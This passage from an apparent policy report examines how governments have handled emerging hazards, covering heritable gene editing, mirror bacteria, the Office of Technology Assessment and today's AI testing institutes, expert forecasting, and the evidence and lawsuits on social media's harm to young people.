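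In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that the girls would resist HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the editing offered little medical benefit. The edits also did not match the natural mutation known to protect people, and nobody could rule out accidental changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA. As with thalidomide, the risk fell on children who could not consent to it.

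He Jiankui did not need a large laboratory or a public grant for this experiment, and he expected it to make him famous. He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none raised the alarm publicly. The public statements also left him room for interpretation. A 2017 report by the American academies had said that clinical trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and he cited it in his defence. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did but carried no penalty.

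A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally in December 2019 and sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third edited child had been born, to another couple. In March 2019 an international group that again included Berg had called on governments to adopt a moratorium, but no binding treaty followed. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

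### How mirror bacteria might do harm

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that contain the same atoms but are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Existing life could not evolve into one because too many molecules would have to change at once. None exists yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create one in 10 to 30 years.

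In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria might spread without much resistance. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and reversed molecules often do not fit immune receptors. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies in animals. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and immune defences usually clear them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

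Mirror bacteria would also have fewer nutrients, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The researchers nevertheless judged that many environments contain enough usable food. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The 38 authors included several people who had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, and most of the group had at first doubted the risk was serious. They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless strong evidence shows it would be safe. They rejected the Asilomar solution of weakened bacteria, because somebody could later remove the weakness or use the same method to make bacteria without it. They also thought society would lose little by not creating mirror organisms. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists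 can produce those without a living mirror cell.

### The response since 2024

Scientists have discussed the warning at several international meetings, most recently in Singapore in September 2026. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium.

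The strongest measure so far is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for several kinds of dangerous biological research. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* quotes a footnote that extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy does not cover purely private work in the way a criminal law would, and no binding global ban exists.

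Some scientists think the danger is less certain than the warning implies. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells. This matters most for microbes that have to attach to particular cells, and is less reassuring about a bacterium that enters through a wound and keeps growing. Nobody has observed either outcome, and the only complete test would be to create the organism.

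Others worry about the effect on useful research. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that making a whole mirror organism was far beyond current methods and that fear of one should not stop work on mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues also want most of that work to continue. The dispute is over which intermediate steps to restrict, and *The Straits Times* reports that there is no consensus.

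The American Society for Microbiology objects more broadly that the American policy's vague definitions and heavy penalties will discourage research needed for future outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed risky experiments, calls this nonsense. The objection is reasonable for ordinary infectious disease research, where scientists may avoid useful studies because they cannot tell whether the ban applies. But it is a weak reason to allow mirror bacteria, which the footnote names and which have few foreseeable uses.

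### The four dates and what a quiet outcome proves

| Date | Recombinant DNA | Heritable gene editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wide deployment | 1982, with human insulin on sale | None; three known births in 2018–19 | None |
| First credible warning | July 1974 | March 2015, for CRISPR | December 2024 |
| First binding rule | June 1976, for NIH-funded work | 1991 in Germany; 2021 in China's criminal law | November 2026, the planned start of the US funding ban |
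| Substantial end of the harm | No harm has appeared | Not yet known; the children are still young | No harm has occurred |

The warning about recombinant DNA came eight years before deployment, a warning lag of minus eight years. The decision lag, from warning to binding rule, was about 23 months for both recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, if a condition on public funding counts as a binding rule. Germany banned heritable editing 24 years before the CRISPR warning, but the ban could not protect children in China because German law did not apply there.

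Recombinant DNA was probably mostly a false alarm, meaning a restriction against a harm that later proves absent or negligible. The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence for this on its own, because successful precautions would also have prevented one. Suppose that in 1976 an expert thought it equally likely that the research was harmless, in that it could never cause an epidemic, or dangerous, with a 30 per cent chance of causing one in each decade if uncontrolled and 1 per cent under strict controls. After a quiet decade under strict controls, the expert should still think there was a 49.7 per cent chance that the research was dangerous. Four more quiet decades without strict controls would lower this to about 19 per cent.

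These figures are invented, but they show why biologists learned more from relaxing the rules than from the pause. The evidence is strongest for ordinary work with E. coli K-12 and weaker for DNA from the most dangerous microbes, because laboratories still handle those microbes under strict containment.

Relaxing a ban on mirror bacteria in stages would be unsafe, because a single escape might be irreversible. Researchers can still test parts of the argument for a ban by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. A strong response from the cells would weaken that argument.

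## The Office of Technology Assessment and other early-warning bodies

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria did so on their own initiative, as did most of the professors who objected to leaded petrol in 1925. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to make early warning a permanent job. OTA advised legislators on new technologies until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Britain and the United States have since set up institutes that test AI models. The institutes can examine a technology more directly than OTA could, but only if its developers cooperate.

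### How the office worked

In the 1960s, members of Congress got most of their technical advice from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money.

Under the 1972 law, OTA's job was to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technology. Six senators and six members of the House sat on its board, split equally between the parties. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies had to give OTA the information it requested. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on evidence others had produced.

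OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985, Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143, but the office also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to short memoranda.

A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, although the board or the director could also start one. Staff worked out the question with contractors and outside advisers, gathered evidence, held workshops and sent a draft to expert reviewers. The report set out the options without recommending one. A full assessment could take 18 months or more.

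OTA had less freedom to look for new hazards than its mandate suggests. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to set its own broad agenda. The board resented this, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, concentrated on answering committees' requests. That probably helped OTA survive, but committee chairs mostly ask about hazards they already know about.

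### A report that mattered and one that came late

The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* credits the office's reports with a vital role in evaluating laws such as the Clean Air Act. The effect of those reports is hard to separate from that of everything else legislators read. OTA's work on lie detectors is a clearer example of its influence.

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors much more widely on federal employees, partly to catch people who leaked secrets. A House committee asked OTA whether the machines worked. That November OTA reported some evidence that they helped in investigations of specific crimes, but very little that they worked for screening employees in general. If one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is right 95 per cent of the time, about 50 honest employees will fail it for every leaker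 it catches. The administration suspended much of its plan in early 1984, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. Supporters of the 1988 law cited OTA's review, though unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for it.

OTA was slower on missile defence. President Reagan announced his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles in March 1983. OTA published its full assessment in September 1985, after Congress had voted about $1.4 billion for the programme's first full year. That was too late to influence the decision to begin, but Congress could still use the report when it voted on later budgets. OTA had published a shorter, sceptical paper in 1984. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme.

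The questions themselves probably explain much of the difference in speed. Researchers had already published studies of lie detectors, so OTA only had to review them, but much of the missile shield was secret or did not yet exist.

### Why Congress closed it

Slowness was probably the most frequent complaint about OTA, even among its supporters. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Others doubted that anybody used the reports. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints that most OTA studies were gathering dust in a warehouse.

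Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and OTA was an easy target for cuts. Senate Republicans argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, said it had done a good job but duplicated other agencies' work. A proposal to cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

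The argument that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated other agencies' work was weak. According to the office's *The OTA Legacy*, the Congressional Research Service provided quick information, and the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes. Neither did long technical studies of what a new technology might do. Congress also weakened these agencies, which were supposed to fill the gap. By 2017 it had cut the Congressional Research Service by 29 per cent and the accounting office by 41 per cent from their 1985 levels, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018).

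The complaint about bias was more serious, because legislators have little use for an advisory body they distrust, even if its analysis is sound. Democrats had controlled the House for the whole of OTA's existence before 1995, and many Republicans doubted that the agency's work was neutral, despite its balanced board.

### Its successors

The accounting office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began assessing technologies in 2002 with a study of biometric border checks. By April 2020 it had published 16 assessments, or fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created a larger unit for science and technology, with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that GAO lacks the structure and autonomy that made OTA successful. But GAO also audits federal spending, so Congress would find it much harder to abolish than OTA.

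The Dutch parliament gets similar advice from the Rathenau Institute, which the science minister set up in 1986. The institute has belonged to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences since 1994. It writes for the public as well as legislators, and because it chooses its own topics, it can study a hazard that no committee has asked about. However, independence from parliament does not guarantee a body's survival. Denmark's government withdrew public funding from a similar board in 2011.

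### Five tasks

Dealing with a hazard involves at least five tasks: noticing it, testing it independently, deciding what to do while the evidence is uncertain, enforcing the decision, and revising the rule as knowledge improves. A society can do some of these well and still fail. Experts noticed the danger of leaded petrol early, but independent testing came decades later. By contrast, governments acted on CFCs before the science was settled and later revised the rules.

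OTA noticed hazards and reviewed other people's tests of them, but Congress had to decide what to do and executive agencies had to enforce those decisions. OTA's critics were therefore right that its reports often changed nothing, but in many cases Congress was as responsible for that as OTA was. Drug regulators are unusual in handling all five tasks, although companies run the trials.

### The AI institutes

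The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that the government should test AI models itself because developers' own safety research followed no common standard and some tests require secret national security knowledge.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to large public computers. It needs that money because a model may succeed at a task only after many attempts, and each attempt uses computing time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that lower-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is.

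Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its findings.

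In October the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISSI's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters say the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the government or the industry. The critics' concern seems stronger while the centre isn't publishing its results, because outsiders cannot compare them with what officials say.

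Neither institute has the legal power to demand a model before release, make a company report an accident, or stop a launch. AISI gets early access through voluntary agreements, which another government can disrupt. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing the latest models again by 12 October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that nobody could count on permanent access. If the September reports are accurate, the American government has more influence over the companies than CAISI's legal powers suggest.

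Unlike AISI, OTA could not run tests, but its board could subpoena documents. A developer may refuse to supply AISI with the model it wants to test.

Britain has begun to discuss closing this gap. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government was planning to change legislation and the way it responds to incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans created no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British policy, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

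A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as drug regulators do with trials. The law would have limited reach, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. The European Union has a larger market and has already passed the AI Act, which allows the European Commission to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and order developers to withdraw them.

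AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It said it knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham made the warning public on 30 November. He also asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he had no power to make them do so.

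| Body | Notice | Test independently | Decide | Enforce | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Yes | Reviewed others' evidence | No | No | Advised |
| GAO's technology unit | Yes | Reviews others' evidence | No | No | Advises |
| Rathenau Institute | Yes | Reviews others' evidence | No | No | Advises |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Yes | Checks companies' trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI | Yes | Yes, if developers agree | No | No | Advises |
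| US CAISSI | Yes | Yes, but no longer publishes | No | No | Advises |

### How well experts foresee change

An early-warning body is more useful if experts can predict what is coming, but their record is poor. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average they barely beat random guessing, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. Tetlock's later tournaments showed that some people forecast much better than others. Even so, accuracy falls quickly for events several years away.

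In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to forecast AI progress. Four of the questions covered three standard tests of AI models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, the AI experts gave about a 25 per cent chance to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The experts put the chance that an AI would reach the Olympiad's gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

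In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. If a government waits to act until the typical expert expects a capability, that capability may already exist.

These results do not show that experts also underestimate the harm. A model can do very well on a test without having much effect outside it. In the 2022 tournament, people who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risks. Experts have also overestimated harm, as biologists did with recombinant DNA.

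Governments can rely less on forecasts by attaching rules to measured capabilities. For example, a government could require stronger security once an AI model can break into well-defended computers. Officials would not need to predict when that will happen, but they would need independent testers with access to the model.

### Anticipation or resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that governments put too much effort into predicting dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, or preventing specific dangers before they do damage, with resilience, or coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He argued that most predicted dangers never materialise, and that money spent preventing the wrong ones is unavailable when an unexpected one arrives. Wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations, he thought, help with almost any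 danger. He also objected to forbidding every trial that might go wrong, because people discover both hazards and safer methods by trying things. But he accepted anticipation where a danger was likely and people understood how to prevent it.

Suppose experts suspect 100 hazards, of which only five are real, and those five are equally harmful. A government can afford to prevent ten of the 100. If it picks at random, it will prevent half of one real hazard on average. Suppose the same money, spent on hospitals and repair crews, would reduce the damage from every real hazard by a fifth. That would do as much good as preventing one real hazard completely, so resilience would be twice as effective as anticipation. But if independent testing helps the government choose well enough that three of its ten picks are real, anticipation is three times as effective as resilience. The two are equally effective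 when one pick in ten is real.

Wildavsky's argument is strong where nobody can tell real hazards from imaginary ones, and it weakens as testing improves. It also depends on the damage being repairable. If mirror bacteria spread through ecosystems as some biologists fear, hospitals could do little about them.

Trial and error also works badly when the people running the trial do not suffer from its errors, as with leaded petrol. Resilience requires somebody to notice a problem, so independent testing is still needed.

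Governments can also use foresight to build resilience without predicting exactly what will go wrong. In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office studied a long, widespread power cut and concluded that essential supplies would start to fail within days. That finding is useful whether a storm or a cyberattack causes the power cut. In Britain, two pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems, according to ITPro. Those repairs should help against human attackers as well as AI systems.

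## Social media

Billions of people joined platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok before any public body had tested how the platforms affected them. Because joining is voluntary and free, it was natural to assume that users were better off. Researchers still disagree about how badly social media affects teenagers' mental health. Even so, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts in December 2025, and in August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion.

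### Why staying away has a cost

Suppose everyone in a school class except one boy makes plans on Instagram. He misses the invitations and the jokes, so he opens an account. He chose freely and is better off than before, but he might have been happier still if none of his classmates had joined. Each classmate who signed up made it a little harder for him to stay away, and had no reason to consider this. That harm is an externality because it fell on someone who was not using the product.

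This externality is also hard to detect, because economists usually infer that a product benefits people from the fact that they choose it. The inference works for bread, because a person who buys none loses nothing when the neighbours buy some. But a teenager can only choose between using Instagram and missing out while their peers use it, so they may use it even if they would prefer that it didn't exist.

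Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call a product a trap if people choose to use it but would prefer that it did not exist. They relate three quantities for each user:

value of having an account = value of the platform's existence − value of being left out

If being left out of a platform is bad, an account looks more valuable because having one avoids that harm. A person can therefore want an account even when the platform's existence makes him worse off.

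Social media companies can profit from making it worse not to use their products. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) points out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. Such features can attract new users without improving the product for existing users.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In 2023, economists ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of each platform how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Real payments depended on the answers. A student who asked for $50 and then drew a random offer of $60 would receive $60 and have to deactivate, while one who drew $40 would keep the account and receive nothing. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than their true amount could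 only make them miss an offer worth taking.

The researchers then asked how much money each student would want to leave if the other participants at their university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked each student about deactivating all participants' accounts at once, including their own.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
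| Payment needed if others are also offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |

Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users attached a negative value to the platform's existence. When the economists included students without accounts, the average payment for everyone to leave rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. The equation above implies that being left out for four weeks costs the average user $79 for TikTok, since 55 = −24 − (−79), and $53 for Instagram.

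The fall from $55 to $39 shows that TikTok users also benefit from each other's presence. So although a tax on social media would help people who stay away, it would leave those who kept their accounts with fewer friends to talk to.

The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Doubt that it would happen doesn't seem to explain the result, because Bursztyn and colleagues found that students who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The students weren't simply expressing a dislike of phones either, since they put a high positive value on map apps in the same kind of experiment.

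The size of the trapped group is less certain. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, far below the 60 per cent implied by their answers about money. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher of the two estimates, 57 per cent. All the participants were adults at college, so the results may not apply to 13-year-olds. Some of the economists also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Still, at least a large minority of users seem to be trapped on either measure.

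### Evidence on mental health

A product can trap people without making them ill, so social media's effect on mental health is a separate question. It is hard to answer because unhappiness may itself lead teenagers to spend more time online. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* cites a US Surgeon General's advisory that more than three hours of social media a day can double children's risk of problems such as depression. That figure is a correlation, so it cannot show how much of the difference social media caused.

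Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got closer to a causal answer in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages. They collected the dates for 775 colleges and matched them with a national survey of students' health. They then compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. If a depression score worsened by 3 points at the colleges with Facebook and by 2 at those without, they would attribute the extra point to Facebook. This assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

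Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened students' mental health by an average of 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of students doing as badly as the worst tenth did before would rise from 10 to 11.6 per cent. As with the IQ points that children lost to lead, a change that is small for each student adds up across a large population. The study also captures harm to students who never joined Facebook, because it covers everybody at a college. But Facebook had no like button or smartphone app at the time, and today's platforms may be better or worse.

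The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. This freed about an hour a day, and the users reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, though they knew less about the news. Before the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 people. Users who deactivated for six weeks reported a better emotional state than those who deactivated for one week, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

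These experiments could overstate or understate the benefit of leaving. Participants know that they have left, and may report feeling better because they expect to. They also miss out because their friends stay, so the benefit could be larger if everybody left together.

Reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health, according to Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*. *Debate*, a journal article on the Australian age limit, points out that most studies observe young people at a single moment and measure their hours online but not what they do there. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that risk depends more on a teenager's vulnerability and on harmful content than on screen time alone.

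The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. He concluded that experiments do not support the claim of harm. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, who think social media does serious damage, objected that he had combined day-long breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks. His average is almost the same as the effects in the studies by Braghieri and Allcott, so part of the dispute is about how to interpret a small effect.

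The larger disagreement is over the rise in teenage depression. The share of American adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8 per cent in 2011 to about 16 per cent in 2019. Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of this. An average effect as small as the one at the colleges would raise the share from 8 per cent to only about 9.3 per cent, so it cannot explain the whole increase. The evidence supports a modest average harm, but a minority could still be severely harmed, and the worst cases are poorly measured. It is also difficult to measure what happens when a whole generation's social life moves online.

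### Immunity in America and new duties in Europe

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's message, partly because it removed other messages. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with a law now known as Section 230, which stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

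The law solved a problem, but courts read it broadly, which removed much of the threat of liability just as the industry began to grow. A columnist in The National who worked in technology at the time recalls that companies largely regulated themselves because the industry was changing too quickly for governments to impose rigid rules. Light regulation of personal data also helped platforms build up the data and profits that some later put into AI. A 1998 American law did require parental consent before websites collected data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13, but usually checked it only by asking for a date of birth.

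The European Union went further with the Digital Services Act of 2022, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. These platforms must assess the risks they create, including risks to children's well-being, and take steps to reduce them. They must also explain how their algorithms work and offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Approved researchers can request internal data, although the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. Unlike drug companies, social media companies can still release a product before assessing many of its effects.

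### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed its minimum age law for social media on 29 November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. According to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), the law covers ten platforms, including YouTube and Reddit, and companies that break it can be fined up to 50 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty.

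Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March 2026. These figures overstate the change, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents. It found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in the first three months.

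Actual use, including browsing without an account, fell by less, from 85.9 per cent of children before the law to 81.5 per cent after three months, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*. Roughly half of those who still had accounts said the platform had never asked for proof of age. Some activity moved elsewhere. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out* reports that daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. The share of parents who did not know their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

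Researchers at Australia's University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the country's social media ban for under-16s took effect and again three months later. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15 and 19 per cent of adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9 to 29 per cent had used somebody else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

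These results show weak enforcement, but they provide little evidence about whether keeping children off social media would improve their mental health. If the economists are right about the trap, a partly enforced limit could make things worse for the children who obey it, because most of their friends are still online. The benefit of leaving should grow as more of their friends leave. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, which may provide a better test.

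Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd, who research technology and society, argued in October 2026 that stricter age checks could force more people to hand over identity documents and push children towards less moderated sites. Opponents are also challenging the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it restricts political communication, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

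### The American trials of 2026

American plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design and the companies' own statements instead of users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media and awarded her $6 million. The same month a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The penalty was $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*.

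A larger case, brought by 29 states in 2023, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states had sued Meta for designing features that encouraged compulsive use by children and for misleading the public about the risks. Meta settled with 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories on 26 August, admitting no wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day.

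Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which $12.1 billion is guaranteed (MLex, 2026). Meta's own figure of $18 billion includes a separate $1 billion deal with Texas (Outlook India, *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States*, 2026). The full $17.1 billion averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

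The changes to the product may matter more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

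An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The time limits last five years, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

Meta will pay the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar features and make matching payments. If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit for teenagers also falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours. Meta has an interest in its rivals adopting similar limits, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. DuPont had a similar reason to prefer international limits on CFCs. Common rules also make the limits easier on teenagers, who lose less by logging off when their friends have to log off too.

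*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some lawyers think parts of the settlement would have violated the right to free speech if a legislature had imposed them. Florida refused to join because its attorney general considered the payments far too small. About 1,200 cases by school districts were still active after the settlement.

### The four dates

| Date | Social media |
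|---|---|
| First wide deployment | 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over |
| First credible warning | Contested: 2011, 2017 or 2022 |
| First binding rule | June 2021 in China; 2023 in the European Union; December 2025 for Australia's age limit |
| Substantial end of the harm | Not yet, and its size is disputed |

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression", but on thin evidence. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues linked rising depression among American teenagers to screen time, using public surveys that other researchers could check. The 2017 article seems the best choice for the first credible warning. The 2022 college study provided much stronger evidence of cause, but a warning can be credible without such evidence. Molina and Rowland, for example, warned about CFCs before anyone had measured any ozone loss.

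China's revised law on protecting minors, which took effect in June 2021, required social networks to provide time controls for children. The decision lag was ten years if the warning came in 2011 and about four years if it came in 2017. If the warning came in 2022, the first rule preceded it. The claim that governments acted too slowly on social media therefore depends on when the evidence became good enough.

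### What earlier action would have needed

Better access to data would have helped, but researchers could have avoided some of the delay without it. The college health survey was already running when Facebook spread, and the dates of Facebook's arrival were public, so they could have done much of the 2022 study a decade earlier. Later features were harder to study from outside the companies, which could test a new feature on a random group of users and keep the results to themselves.

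In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents showing that the company had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers. In one internal survey, 32 per cent of girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Such answers do not prove that Instagram was the cause, but outside scientists could have investigated further if the company had published them.

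A legal duty would have brought some of this evidence out sooner, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states in the Oakland case relied heavily on Meta's internal research, which they obtained this way. Section 230 therefore limited compensation and, by discouraging lawsuits, also kept evidence out of public view. The 2026 cases succeeded without Congress repealing it, so suits over design might have worked earlier, although it is uncertain whether judges would have accepted them.

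Governments still lack agreement on the harm social media does, but the less a rule burdens users, the less agreement it needs. Banning teenagers from social media takes away friendships and information as well as risks, so it requires fairly strong evidence. Turning off night-time notifications by default causes users almost no inconvenience and is easy to reverse. A regulator could also have required large platforms to introduce major features in a few randomly chosen regions first, with outside researchers measuring the effects. Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges accidentally allowed a similar comparison. Australia's age limit took effect nationwide on one day, so its evaluators can't compare regions with and without the limit.

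## Frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

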